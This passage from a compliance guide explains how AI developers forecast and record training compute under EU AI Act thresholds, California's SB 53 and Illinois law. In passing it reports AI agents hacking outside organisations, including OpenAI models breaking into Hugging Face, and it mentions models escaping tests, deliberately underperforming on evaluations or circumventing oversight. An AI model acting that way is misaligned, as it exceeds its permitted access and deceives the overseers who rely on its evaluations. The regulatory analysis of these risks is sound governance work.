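| Reinforcement learning, planned | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Total | 8.7 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 1.34 × 10^25 |

The ranges are invented, but the lopsided one for reinforcement learning is realistic because teams often extend a run that is still improving the model and rarely use much less compute than they planned. The high total is 30% above the best estimate, which is the limit of the error margin the Commission accepts. Adding up all the high figures is pessimistic, since the stages are unlikely to overrun together, but this matters little when one stage accounts for most of the uncertainty.

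Where a developer has only one rough number, it can apply the 30% margin to the whole, so that an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 may already be at the threshold. This suggests a set of alert levels:

| Forecast for 10^25 | Forecast for 10^26 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | Updates the forecast every month and before each new training stage |
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 | Checks the count by a second method and begins preparing for the duties above the threshold |
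| 10^25 | 10^26 | Notifies the Commission within two weeks, or has the state-law duties in place before training starts |

The lowest level leaves room for later training to double the total. A developer that plans unusually heavy reinforcement learning should set that level lower. Developers should also compare the high end of their estimated range with the levels, so a model with a best estimate of 6.5 × 10^24 and a high estimate of 9 × 10^24 is at the middle level.

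Deciding whether to notify is hardest when the best estimate is just below the threshold and the high estimate is above it. The Commission doesn't put a number on "reasonably likely". If the best estimate is 9.8 × 10^24, the model has close to an even chance of crossing, and the developer would find it difficult to argue later that this was unforeseeable. That argument is much stronger if the best estimate is 8 × 10^24 and the high estimate is 1.05 × 10^25. An informal conversation with the AI Office makes sense in either case, and the developer can also cap the training budget if someone will enforce the cap.

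A named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to refuse a training run and send a notice. A committee that meets monthly would miss a two-week deadline about half the time. The person shouldn't be the head of the team that wants the compute, who has a reason to prefer a low forecast. Any team that wants to train a model above the lowest alert level would need this person's approval, and the date of the approval would usually settle when the company knew. A separate stop at, say, 9 × 10^24 FLOP of actual compute would catch runs that overshoot their forecast.

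### Contesting the classification

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption at 10^25 bears the burden of proof. The guidelines allow it to argue either that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that they do but the model still presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

The second argument looks very hard to win. The Commission does not accept that existing or planned safeguards make a model free of systemic risk. It sees them as a way of meeting the duties rather than a reason for exemption. A developer would have to point to something about the model itself, and the guidelines give no example.

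An argument about capabilities is more likely to succeed. The developer should supply its benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts based on how similar models improve with scale. The Commission also strongly advises including anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, number of parameters, quantity and preparation of data, training techniques, expected use of tools, and the length of text the model can handle. The evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so a few low scores are unlikely to be enough.

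The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. This favours a model like the one in the example, which barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP at 1.03 × 10^25 and used about 1% of the compute of today's leading models, if David Sacks's figure of 10^27 is right. Low compute isn't conclusive, since distillation can make a small model unusually capable. But if the model's benchmark results are also far behind the leaders', the Commission would seem to have little basis for insisting that it matches them.

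The developer's obligations continue while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its response. A rejection confirms the model as a systemic-risk model, and the developer's duties date from when the model first met the condition. A developer that stopped its evaluations after filing its arguments would then have been in breach since it stopped.

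If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the systemic-risk duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. Another large round of reinforcement learning could easily be such a change. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and can also designate the model under Annex XIII.

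Article 52 appears to give developers no second attempt after a refusal, though they could challenge the decision in the EU courts. The six-monthly reassessment is only for models designated under Annex XIII. Developers therefore have a reason to send complete evidence the first time, even if that means running extra benchmarks during the two weeks.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Above that level, the Commission expects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk to change significantly, in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen.

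Suppose the successor, trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is available as open weights. A company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A hospital group that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the original, stays below this limit. A software company that adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, or 37.5%, becomes a provider. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, so the software company has to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover its own changes.

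The EU test is relative because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model, and a fixed figure would miss major changes to small models. But a company can add a great deal of compute to a very large model without becoming a provider. California's SB 1047 instead set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two limits are almost equal for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the EU limit is 3.3 × 10^26, eleven times SB 1047's. Reinforcement learning on that scale could change what a model can do, so the fixed rule seems safer for the largest models.

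If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the test uses one third of the relevant legal threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk original and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This fallback is usually much stricter than the ordinary test. For example, a company that adds 10^23 FLOP to an original trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has added only about 1% to its compute, but would be a provider under the fallback. Estimating the original's compute could spare the company the paperwork that follows.

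Whether Thomson Reuters counts as a provider of Thomson, the model from the previous section, could depend on that estimate. Thomson's final run took at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If Alibaba trained the original model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 15 trillion tokens, the limit of one third of the original compute is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters could be a provider. If Alibaba used more than about 18 trillion tokens, the run would be under the limit. The result also depends on how much of the final run's compute went to parameter updates, because only that compute counts when the original model is outside the systemic-risk class.

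The one-third rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. In the worked example, the first model had used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning added 2.5 × 10^24. If a different company had done the reinforcement learning, it would have added 32% of the original compute, or less if only parameter updates count. That company would not have become a provider under the indicative test, even though the finished model took 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP to train. There might then be nobody responsible for the systemic-risk duties that would have applied if the first developer had finished the model itself. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

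The guidelines don't specify whether several smaller modifications by the same company add up. Adding them is safer, since the Commission is interested in how much the model has changed. Work that a contractor does on the original developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, who made the modification may depend on who controls the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers may therefore have to count its customers' training compute as its own.

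The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the original model's training compute. But *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an article by a working group of early adopters on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls misclassification a significant compliance risk. The risk will grow as companies spend more on reinforcement learning with open-weight models.

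### Models kept for internal use

The EU's notification rules are written for models that the developer means to put on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules also cover a model that never leaves the company. The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume internal models are outside the AI Act. The EU has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

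The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, where a service for others depends on the model or its use affects people's rights in the EU. This is the best evidence that the Act covers models used internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) considers further arguments from the Act's rules on AI systems, which can apply when a company puts a system into service or when people in the EU use its output. Under one recital, a developer's own model counts as placed on the market when the developer puts a system containing it into service. If a company can put a system into service by using it internally, the Act would cover the model inside.

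Three provisions support the opposite view. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A second provision exempts research, testing and development before release, and a third exempts models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners concludes that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act, so incidents in a test environment may not be covered. Pistillo regards the question as open but thinks the provisions are compatible if each is read narrowly enough.

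The strength of each side's case depends on what the model does. An unreleased model that a company in Dublin uses to screen job applicants appears to be covered, because it affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot is probably covered too, because the service depends on it. A model that helps train the next public model is harder to classify, since the developer can say it would have trained that next model anyway, only more slowly. A model that is still being tested fits the exemptions well, even if it escapes from the test. Andrš's warning therefore seems right for models in everyday use, while Huijts has the stronger argument on testing.

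Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Lifecycle coverage helps with a model that the developer later releases. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under today's rules, a developer in that position would owe notice because it planned to put the model on the market. Virkkunen's statement does not settle how the rules treat a model that the developer never intends to release. Herbosch (2026) makes a similar point about incidents in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act but that a developer might not have to report the next one.

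SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty because a company becomes a frontier developer by training the model, whether or not it releases the model. In the EU, a developer that trains an internal model above 10^25 FLOP may not have to notify, but it risks a fine if it doesn't. Notifying costs much less than a fine, and the developer can state in the notice that it does not accept that the Act applies.

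## Records to build into the training system

Developers start a forecast of a model's compute from the compute they have already used, and much of that information is lost unless someone saves it at the time. Years later, an engineer can still read the number of parameters from the weights and look up a chip's peak speed. But the engineer cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the model trained on, or which earlier version the training started from. A cloud bill gives the month's total chip-hours, not the hours for each model, and the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, may delete its logs after a few weeks.

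Reinforcement learning leaves the worst gap in the records, because developers often discard the answers they reject. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning took the 70-billion-parameter model from 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose 1.4 × 10^24 of that went into generating 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the rest into training on the 2.6 trillion tokens that were accepted. If only the accepted answers remain a year later, anyone who recalculates the total from them will get 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model never reached the EU threshold.

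A developer therefore has to record the chip-hours of each job, the data each stage used, and the checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) that each job started from. It also needs to know which training run each deployed version came from.

### The compute ledger

The ledger has one line for each job, and software can fill in most of it.

| Field | What it contains | Where it comes from |
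|---|---|---|
| Job | A unique number, the owner, start and end times, and any job or AI agent that launched it | Scheduler |
| Model family | The model or project the work is for | Tag at launch |
| Parent checkpoint | The exact weights the job starts from, or "none" | Tag at launch |
| Stage | Pre-training, fine-tuning, data generation, reinforcement learning, evaluation or research | Tag at launch |
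| Chip type | The chip and number format, which determine peak speed | Scheduler |
| Chip-hours | Number of chips multiplied by hours | Scheduler, checked against the bill |
| Utilisation | Average share of peak speed, as measured | Training program |
| Tokens | Tokens generated and tokens trained on, in separate entries | Training program |
| Data version | A fixed identifier for the exact data set | Tag at launch |
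| Counted or excluded | The decision under each law, with the reason | Compliance staff |

The table below shows invented entries for the same model, plus an earlier failed pre-training attempt. The reinforcement-learning run has two lines because generation and updates use the chips very differently. All jobs ran on H100 chips in 16-bit format.

| Field | Pre-training | Failed pre-training | Reinforcement learning, generation | Reinforcement learning, updates |
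|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1187 | 1042 | 2310 | 2311 |
| Model family | M1 | M1 | M1 | M1 |
| Parent checkpoint | None | None | M1-synthetic | M1-synthetic |
| Chip-hours | 4.42 million | 373,000 | 2.62 million | 876,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 38% | 15% | 35% |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 10 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Data version | corpus-4 | corpus-3 | tasks-2 | tasks-2, accepted answers |
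| Operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| EU count | Counted | Excluded, weights discarded | Counted | Counted |
| SB 53 count | Counted | Disputed, no exclusions in the law | Counted | Counted |

The developer can exclude job 1042 only as long as nobody uses its weights. If a researcher later merges one of its checkpoints into M1 because it is good at mathematics, the compute used to train that checkpoint counts toward M1's total. The ledger should therefore keep full records of excluded jobs, and the software should flag any new job that lists an excluded checkpoint as its parent.

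### Why to record work that no law counts today

Published accounting standards differ on what to count. The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out discarded branches of a model and accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that such exclusions let a developer hide large parts of its work. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

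| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | Counted |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Another company's open weights | Counted | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training done only to reduce risks to society | No separate exemption | Not mentioned | Excluded |

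Casper and colleagues have the better argument about gaming, but they are proposing rules for regulators, and no current law requires a developer to count everything on their list. The rules can also change quickly. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train them. If a later change added compute to the count instead, a developer that had recorded only what the law counted at the time would be unable to recalculate its total. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting compute by default, with specific exclusions, which is also a good way for a developer to keep its own ledger.

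Casper and colleagues want developers to give regulators an itemised report listing each activity's purpose, calculation, final cost and compute, and the basis for any estimate. Developers would also explain any reliance on open resources and any claim that the work only reduced risk. Most of this could come from the ledger if it also had columns for cost and purpose. The cost column would also help a developer keep the three-year spending record it would need under the FRONTIER Act.

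### Tags and the version registry

Jobs are easiest to label before they start, when their owners still know what they are for. The scheduler can refuse any job that lacks a model family, parent checkpoint, stage or data version. Researchers will resent entering these details for a ten-minute test, so small jobs need an exemption. A job of 1,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.014% of the EU threshold. But a thousand such jobs would reach 14%, so the exemption needs a monthly limit for each team.

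Sometimes an AI agent, rather than a person, launches a job while working on something else. The scheduler should copy the tags from the agent's own job to any job the agent launches, and record the link between the two.

The model-version registry is a list of every checkpoint that someone might use again. Each entry names the checkpoint's parent or parents, the job that made it, and any product that runs it. The entry identifies the checkpoint by a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if even one parameter changes. File names are much less reliable, since two teams can easily give different checkpoints the same name.

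Software can use the ledger and the registry to calculate a checkpoint's cumulative compute by tracing its ancestors back to the first run and adding each counted job once, so that a merged model's shared base is counted only once. If the model family began with another company's weights, the first entry should give an estimate of the compute used to train them and the source of that estimate.

The registry can also connect a deployed model to its training run. When a server loads a model, it can hash the weights and look up the result. If the hash is missing from the registry, the developer cannot trace the deployed version. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on FAR.AI's website, describes a similar need among outside auditors, who want to know whether the running model is the one that evaluators tested or a modified version for which the results no longer hold. According to the report, proving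 to an outsider that the two models match while keeping the weights secret appears feasible with current methods.

### Evaluation points

The training program can save and register a checkpoint at fixed compute intervals, then run a short set of tests on it. With an interval of 10^24 FLOP, pre-training M1 would produce six checkpoints, about three days apart on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Full evaluations would still happen less often.

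Developers should schedule capability tests by cumulative compute so that testing continues through post-training. If each team tests on its own calendar, a model can go through two rounds of reinforcement learning between tests. Testing at regular compute intervals also records how capability changes with compute, which the developer would need to show if it contested the EU presumption before training ended.

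The saved weights are useful too, because an evaluator can later run tests on them that did not exist when they were saved. In 16-bit format, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, so keeping six extra copies is a small expense next to the training run. The files needed to resume training are larger, so the developer can keep them for fewer checkpoints.

### Records from suppliers

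Cloud companies already keep much of the hardware information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power use among the data they collect, and rates monitoring based on these records as deployable now. The main weakness is that each supplier sees only its own machines, so if a developer trains partly in its own data centre and partly with two cloud companies, only the developer can calculate the total compute.

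It should ask for this data by job, in machine-readable form, and write the requirement into the contract. A monthly invoice is not enough because it usually cannot separate two models that shared a cluster. Ansari also describes a proposal for suppliers to track each customer's chip-hours and warn them at set fractions of a legal threshold. That could be a useful backup, but the supplier would not know how much compute the model had used elsewhere.

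A developer has to get utilisation data from the chips or the training program. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations. These counters are suitable for a developer honestly measuring its own training run, but they are a weak safeguard against a dishonest operator because software can access them and Nvidia designed them for finding faults.

When a developer buys synthetic data through another company's API, it has no chip-hours to record. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI models in use, finds that all four vendors it covers already return token counts with each request, but the developer still has to estimate the model's number of active parameters. If it buys a trillion tokens of output from a model with between 50 and 200 billion active parameters, generating them took between 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the high figure is only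 4% of the EU threshold, so a rough estimate is good enough unless the developer's own model is already very close to the threshold.

### Dean and Larsen's logging proposal

The most developed public design for this kind of logging has a different purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from making models more capable. Anyone relying on such a promise would need to know how a company was using its chips, so the proposal begins with a method for finding out.

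The company first logs every workload on its chips. Each entry includes the chip-hours, chip type, time window, and user or owner. Entries for research jobs also list the code and data sets, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents the job started. Entries for models in use also include the model, the tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids storing one.

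The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its capacity is idle. It uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the rest into work that makes AI more capable and work that does not. Work that benefits both safety and capability counts as capability work. In the proposal's example, the company finds that 64% of its compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customer use that it later trains on.

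Third, the company publishes this breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, estimated error rate, and short descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in their SB 53 safety frameworks. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, but no company has yet built such a system. In a blog version published a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and that they released the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

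The European Commission's 30% margin applies to one model's total, so comparing it with that 6% doesn't show that the proposal is five times more precise than a developer needs. If the 6% is a share of all a company's compute, several models could go undetected within it. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, more than seven times California's threshold.

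| | Dean and Larsen's disclosures | Compute ledger for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of the company's compute goes to capabilities work? | How much compute has this model used in total? |
| Period | Two weeks, for example | The life of the model and its ancestors |
| Unit | Chip-hours, adjusted for chip type | Operations |
| Needs utilisation | Only to improve the conversion between chips | Yes, for the hardware count |
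| Needs parent checkpoints | No | Yes |
| Main worry | Hidden or misclassified compute | Lost or incomplete records |

The difference in purpose also affects who has to trust the records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor of a slowdown must confirm how visible chips are used and rule out hidden ones. Threshold laws have so far been much less demanding. Ansari finds that the compute rules in the EU and in the former US executive order rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. A slowdown may also require verifying more than a model's total compute. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that, for agreements between rival states, checking high-level totals such as a model's training FLOP would probably not be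 enough.

A developer preparing for the thresholds can still borrow two of Dean and Larsen's fields. One links each job to the agent that launched it, which ordinary scheduler logs may not record. The other notes whether output feeds into training, which matters because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer trains on answers its chatbot gave to customers, the compute used to generate those answers arguably counts too, although the guidelines do not mention this case. But Dean and Larsen's log does not list a model for research jobs, so a developer that copied it exactly could not add up a model's training compute.

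### Signs that the records are failing

A developer can detect untagged jobs by comparing the chip-hours in its ledger with those on its bill. Suppose it is billed for 7.2 million chip-hours on a cluster of 10,000 H100s in a 30-day month. The ledger accounts for 6.3 million, and another 300,000 were idle. The missing 600,000 could have performed 8.5 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation, enough to take a model from 9.3 × 10^24 operations past the EU threshold. The developer should make this comparison every month, while people still remember what they ran. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training from power use and other signals with 95% accuracy, which could narrow the search, though they would not reveal which model the work was for.

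Teams often lose track of a checkpoint's lineage when they merge and one team's checkpoints enter the other's storage without their history. The signs are an entry with no parent, two different hashes under one name, or a deployed model that matches nothing in the registry. For example, a checkpoint may have gone through 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, but nobody knows whether it started from M1 before or after the synthetic-data stage. Its total is either 8.8 × 10^24 or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Comparing its weights with both possible parents may show which one it came from, since a model usually stays closer to its parent than to other versions. If the comparison is inconclusive, the safe course is to use the higher total. The teams can avoid the problem by registering every checkpoint before either old storage system closes.

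The ledger also lets software compare the hardware count with the architecture count for every large job. If they differ by more than 30%, the developer cannot justify saying that its estimate is within the Commission's margin until it finds out why. It can often tell from the ratio where to look first. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods among the ways to verify a declared figure, so a regulator may make the same comparison.

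| Hardware count divided by architecture count | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About 1.3 | The chips recalculated intermediate results to save memory |
| About 2 | Wrong peak speed for the number format, or pre-training utilisation applied to chips that were generating text |
| About 2.5 | No allowance for utilisation, when the true figure was 40% |
| About 3 | The architecture count includes only the forward pass |
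| Well below 1 | Missing chip-hours, or total parameters used in place of active ones |

M1's reinforcement learning would produce the second of these. Its two jobs used 3.5 million chip-hours. Applying the pre-training utilisation of 40% to those hours gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twice the correct figure.

### How long to keep the records

The Commission's annex on training compute sets no retention period, but developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

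Neither rule clearly covers the job records behind a compute figure, so the developer has to choose how long to keep them. A sensible minimum would be ten years after the last model in a family goes on the market, extended for as long as anyone can still use a version of it. The period should start from that market date rather than from the training run, because developers can reuse old weights in new models. If M1 finished training in 2026 and the developer merged it into a model released in 2030, M1's pre-training records would matter until at least 2040.

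The developer can delete the bulkiest material much sooner. Minute-by-minute utilisation readings have little value once someone has checked the monthly averages against the bill. The ledger and registry are small enough to keep in full, and a copy outside the training cluster preserves them when the developer replaces the cluster or changes supplier.

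## Evaluations and documents to have ready before release

A compute ledger shows a developer when its duties begin. Meeting those duties requires testing the model, deciding whether it is safe enough to release, and explaining that decision to regulators and the public.

The most detailed guide for models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter sets out ten commitments, including a company-wide safety framework and a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act.

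### Who has signed

By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories.

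A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties and is free to meet them in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. But it has to justify its methods from scratch if the AI Office asks for evidence. The simplest preparation is to go through the Code measure by measure, note what the company does instead, and give a reason for each difference. Meta would not start from nothing, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists its Frontier AI Framework among twelve published by developers. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

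The AI Office is already checking this work. It asked about external evaluations in its August requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

A developer that has only just crossed the threshold will find the chapter burdensome, because it was not written with small developers in mind. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. It also includes a warning that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. Small and medium-sized companies are allowed to give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help.

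### The safety framework

A signatory's framework describes how the developer assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

A developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, so the framework is due at most six weeks after the developer learns this. That is very little time to write a document that commits the whole company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that anyone may copy. It marks each passage as coming from the Code, from California's SB 53 or from neither. METR warns that the template may not be fully compliant and does not claim that it reduces risk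 to acceptable levels.

The risk tiers are the hardest part to write. For each main risk, the developer defines levels of capability that it can measure, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then describes the safeguards each level would need and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest level reached so far. An earlier version of METR's template sets one cyber tier at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A team can test for that, but not for a tier defined only as "dangerous cyber abilities".

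The framework also names the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code's standard arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. That executive would be a good person to give the power to refuse a training run. In a small company, one board member can take on most of the oversight.

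After release, the developer reviews the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or a change in its methods calls it into question.

### Identifying risks and testing for them

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

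These scenarios determine how much effort the evaluators must put into drawing out the model's abilities. If a scenario involves a criminal group with several skilled programmers attacking a hospital, the group would give the model hacking tools, try many prompts and perhaps fine-tune it, so the evaluators must do at least as much. This is called elicitation, and without it a test may measure only how well the model performs for someone who isn't trying very hard. The evaluators also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because refusals can hide an ability, and they must look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

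The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Four weeks is not enough if a developer spends three of them repairing its test environment. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen has mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes.

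Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They need expertise in the risk, experience running evaluations, and adequate security. If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without outside testing, but it must treat the missing check as an additional uncertainty. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A developer slightly above the threshold may be able to avoid this requirement. The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have reached the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, barring negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. The developer must also know the reference model well, including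 its architecture and safeguards. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, might qualify as a reference model, although its weights and public documentation may not provide enough information. A developer with a model at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP has reason to investigate this option before hiring anyone.

### The release decision and the Model Report

The developer then compares the results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that may fail. If a tier begins at a 50% success rate and the model scores 44%, a cautious developer would probably treat the tier as reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar practice, in which the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

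If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Otherwise it can proceed, and it explains why in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time of release. The report gives:

- the model's design, capabilities, expected uses and intended behaviour
- the reasons the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
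- all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples make it harder to present only flattering examples. They also require the evaluation software to save complete transcripts from the beginning.

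A developer that can't finish the full report in time may deliver it up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The extension therefore doesn't postpone the decision on whether to proceed.

If further training materially changes the model, the developer must repeat the full assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. The developer must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

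The Code has no special procedure for a model that is already on the market when further training takes it past 10^25 FLOP. Its rule on updates suggests that the developer should finish the first Model Report before releasing the newly trained version.

### What California and Illinois add

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, listed in AGORA's copy of the law. Many also appear in the Code, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance. The law sets no standard for how good the approach must be. But a developer must follow its framework once published, so a company that makes an ambitious promise and later ignores it could be fined.

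Under SB 53, the transparency report that a large developer publishes at release must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the Code, SB 53 does not require the developer to use outside evaluators.

SB 53 has stricter requirements for internal use. The developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Regular summaries of internal-use risk can also be due long before release, so the evaluation team needs to know when staff start using an unfinished model for real work.

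Illinois requires similar summaries, which go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Its main addition is an independent audit. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028 under the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

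The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, recommends improvements, and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state agency. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives the state an explicit right to see the full report, which makes the audit a weaker check on a developer that redacts heavily.

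A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework. It does not evaluate the model, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. To prepare for the audit, the developer needs dated evidence that it did what it promised, such as test results, approvals and minutes of release decisions. A trial audit in 2027 would show which of these are missing.

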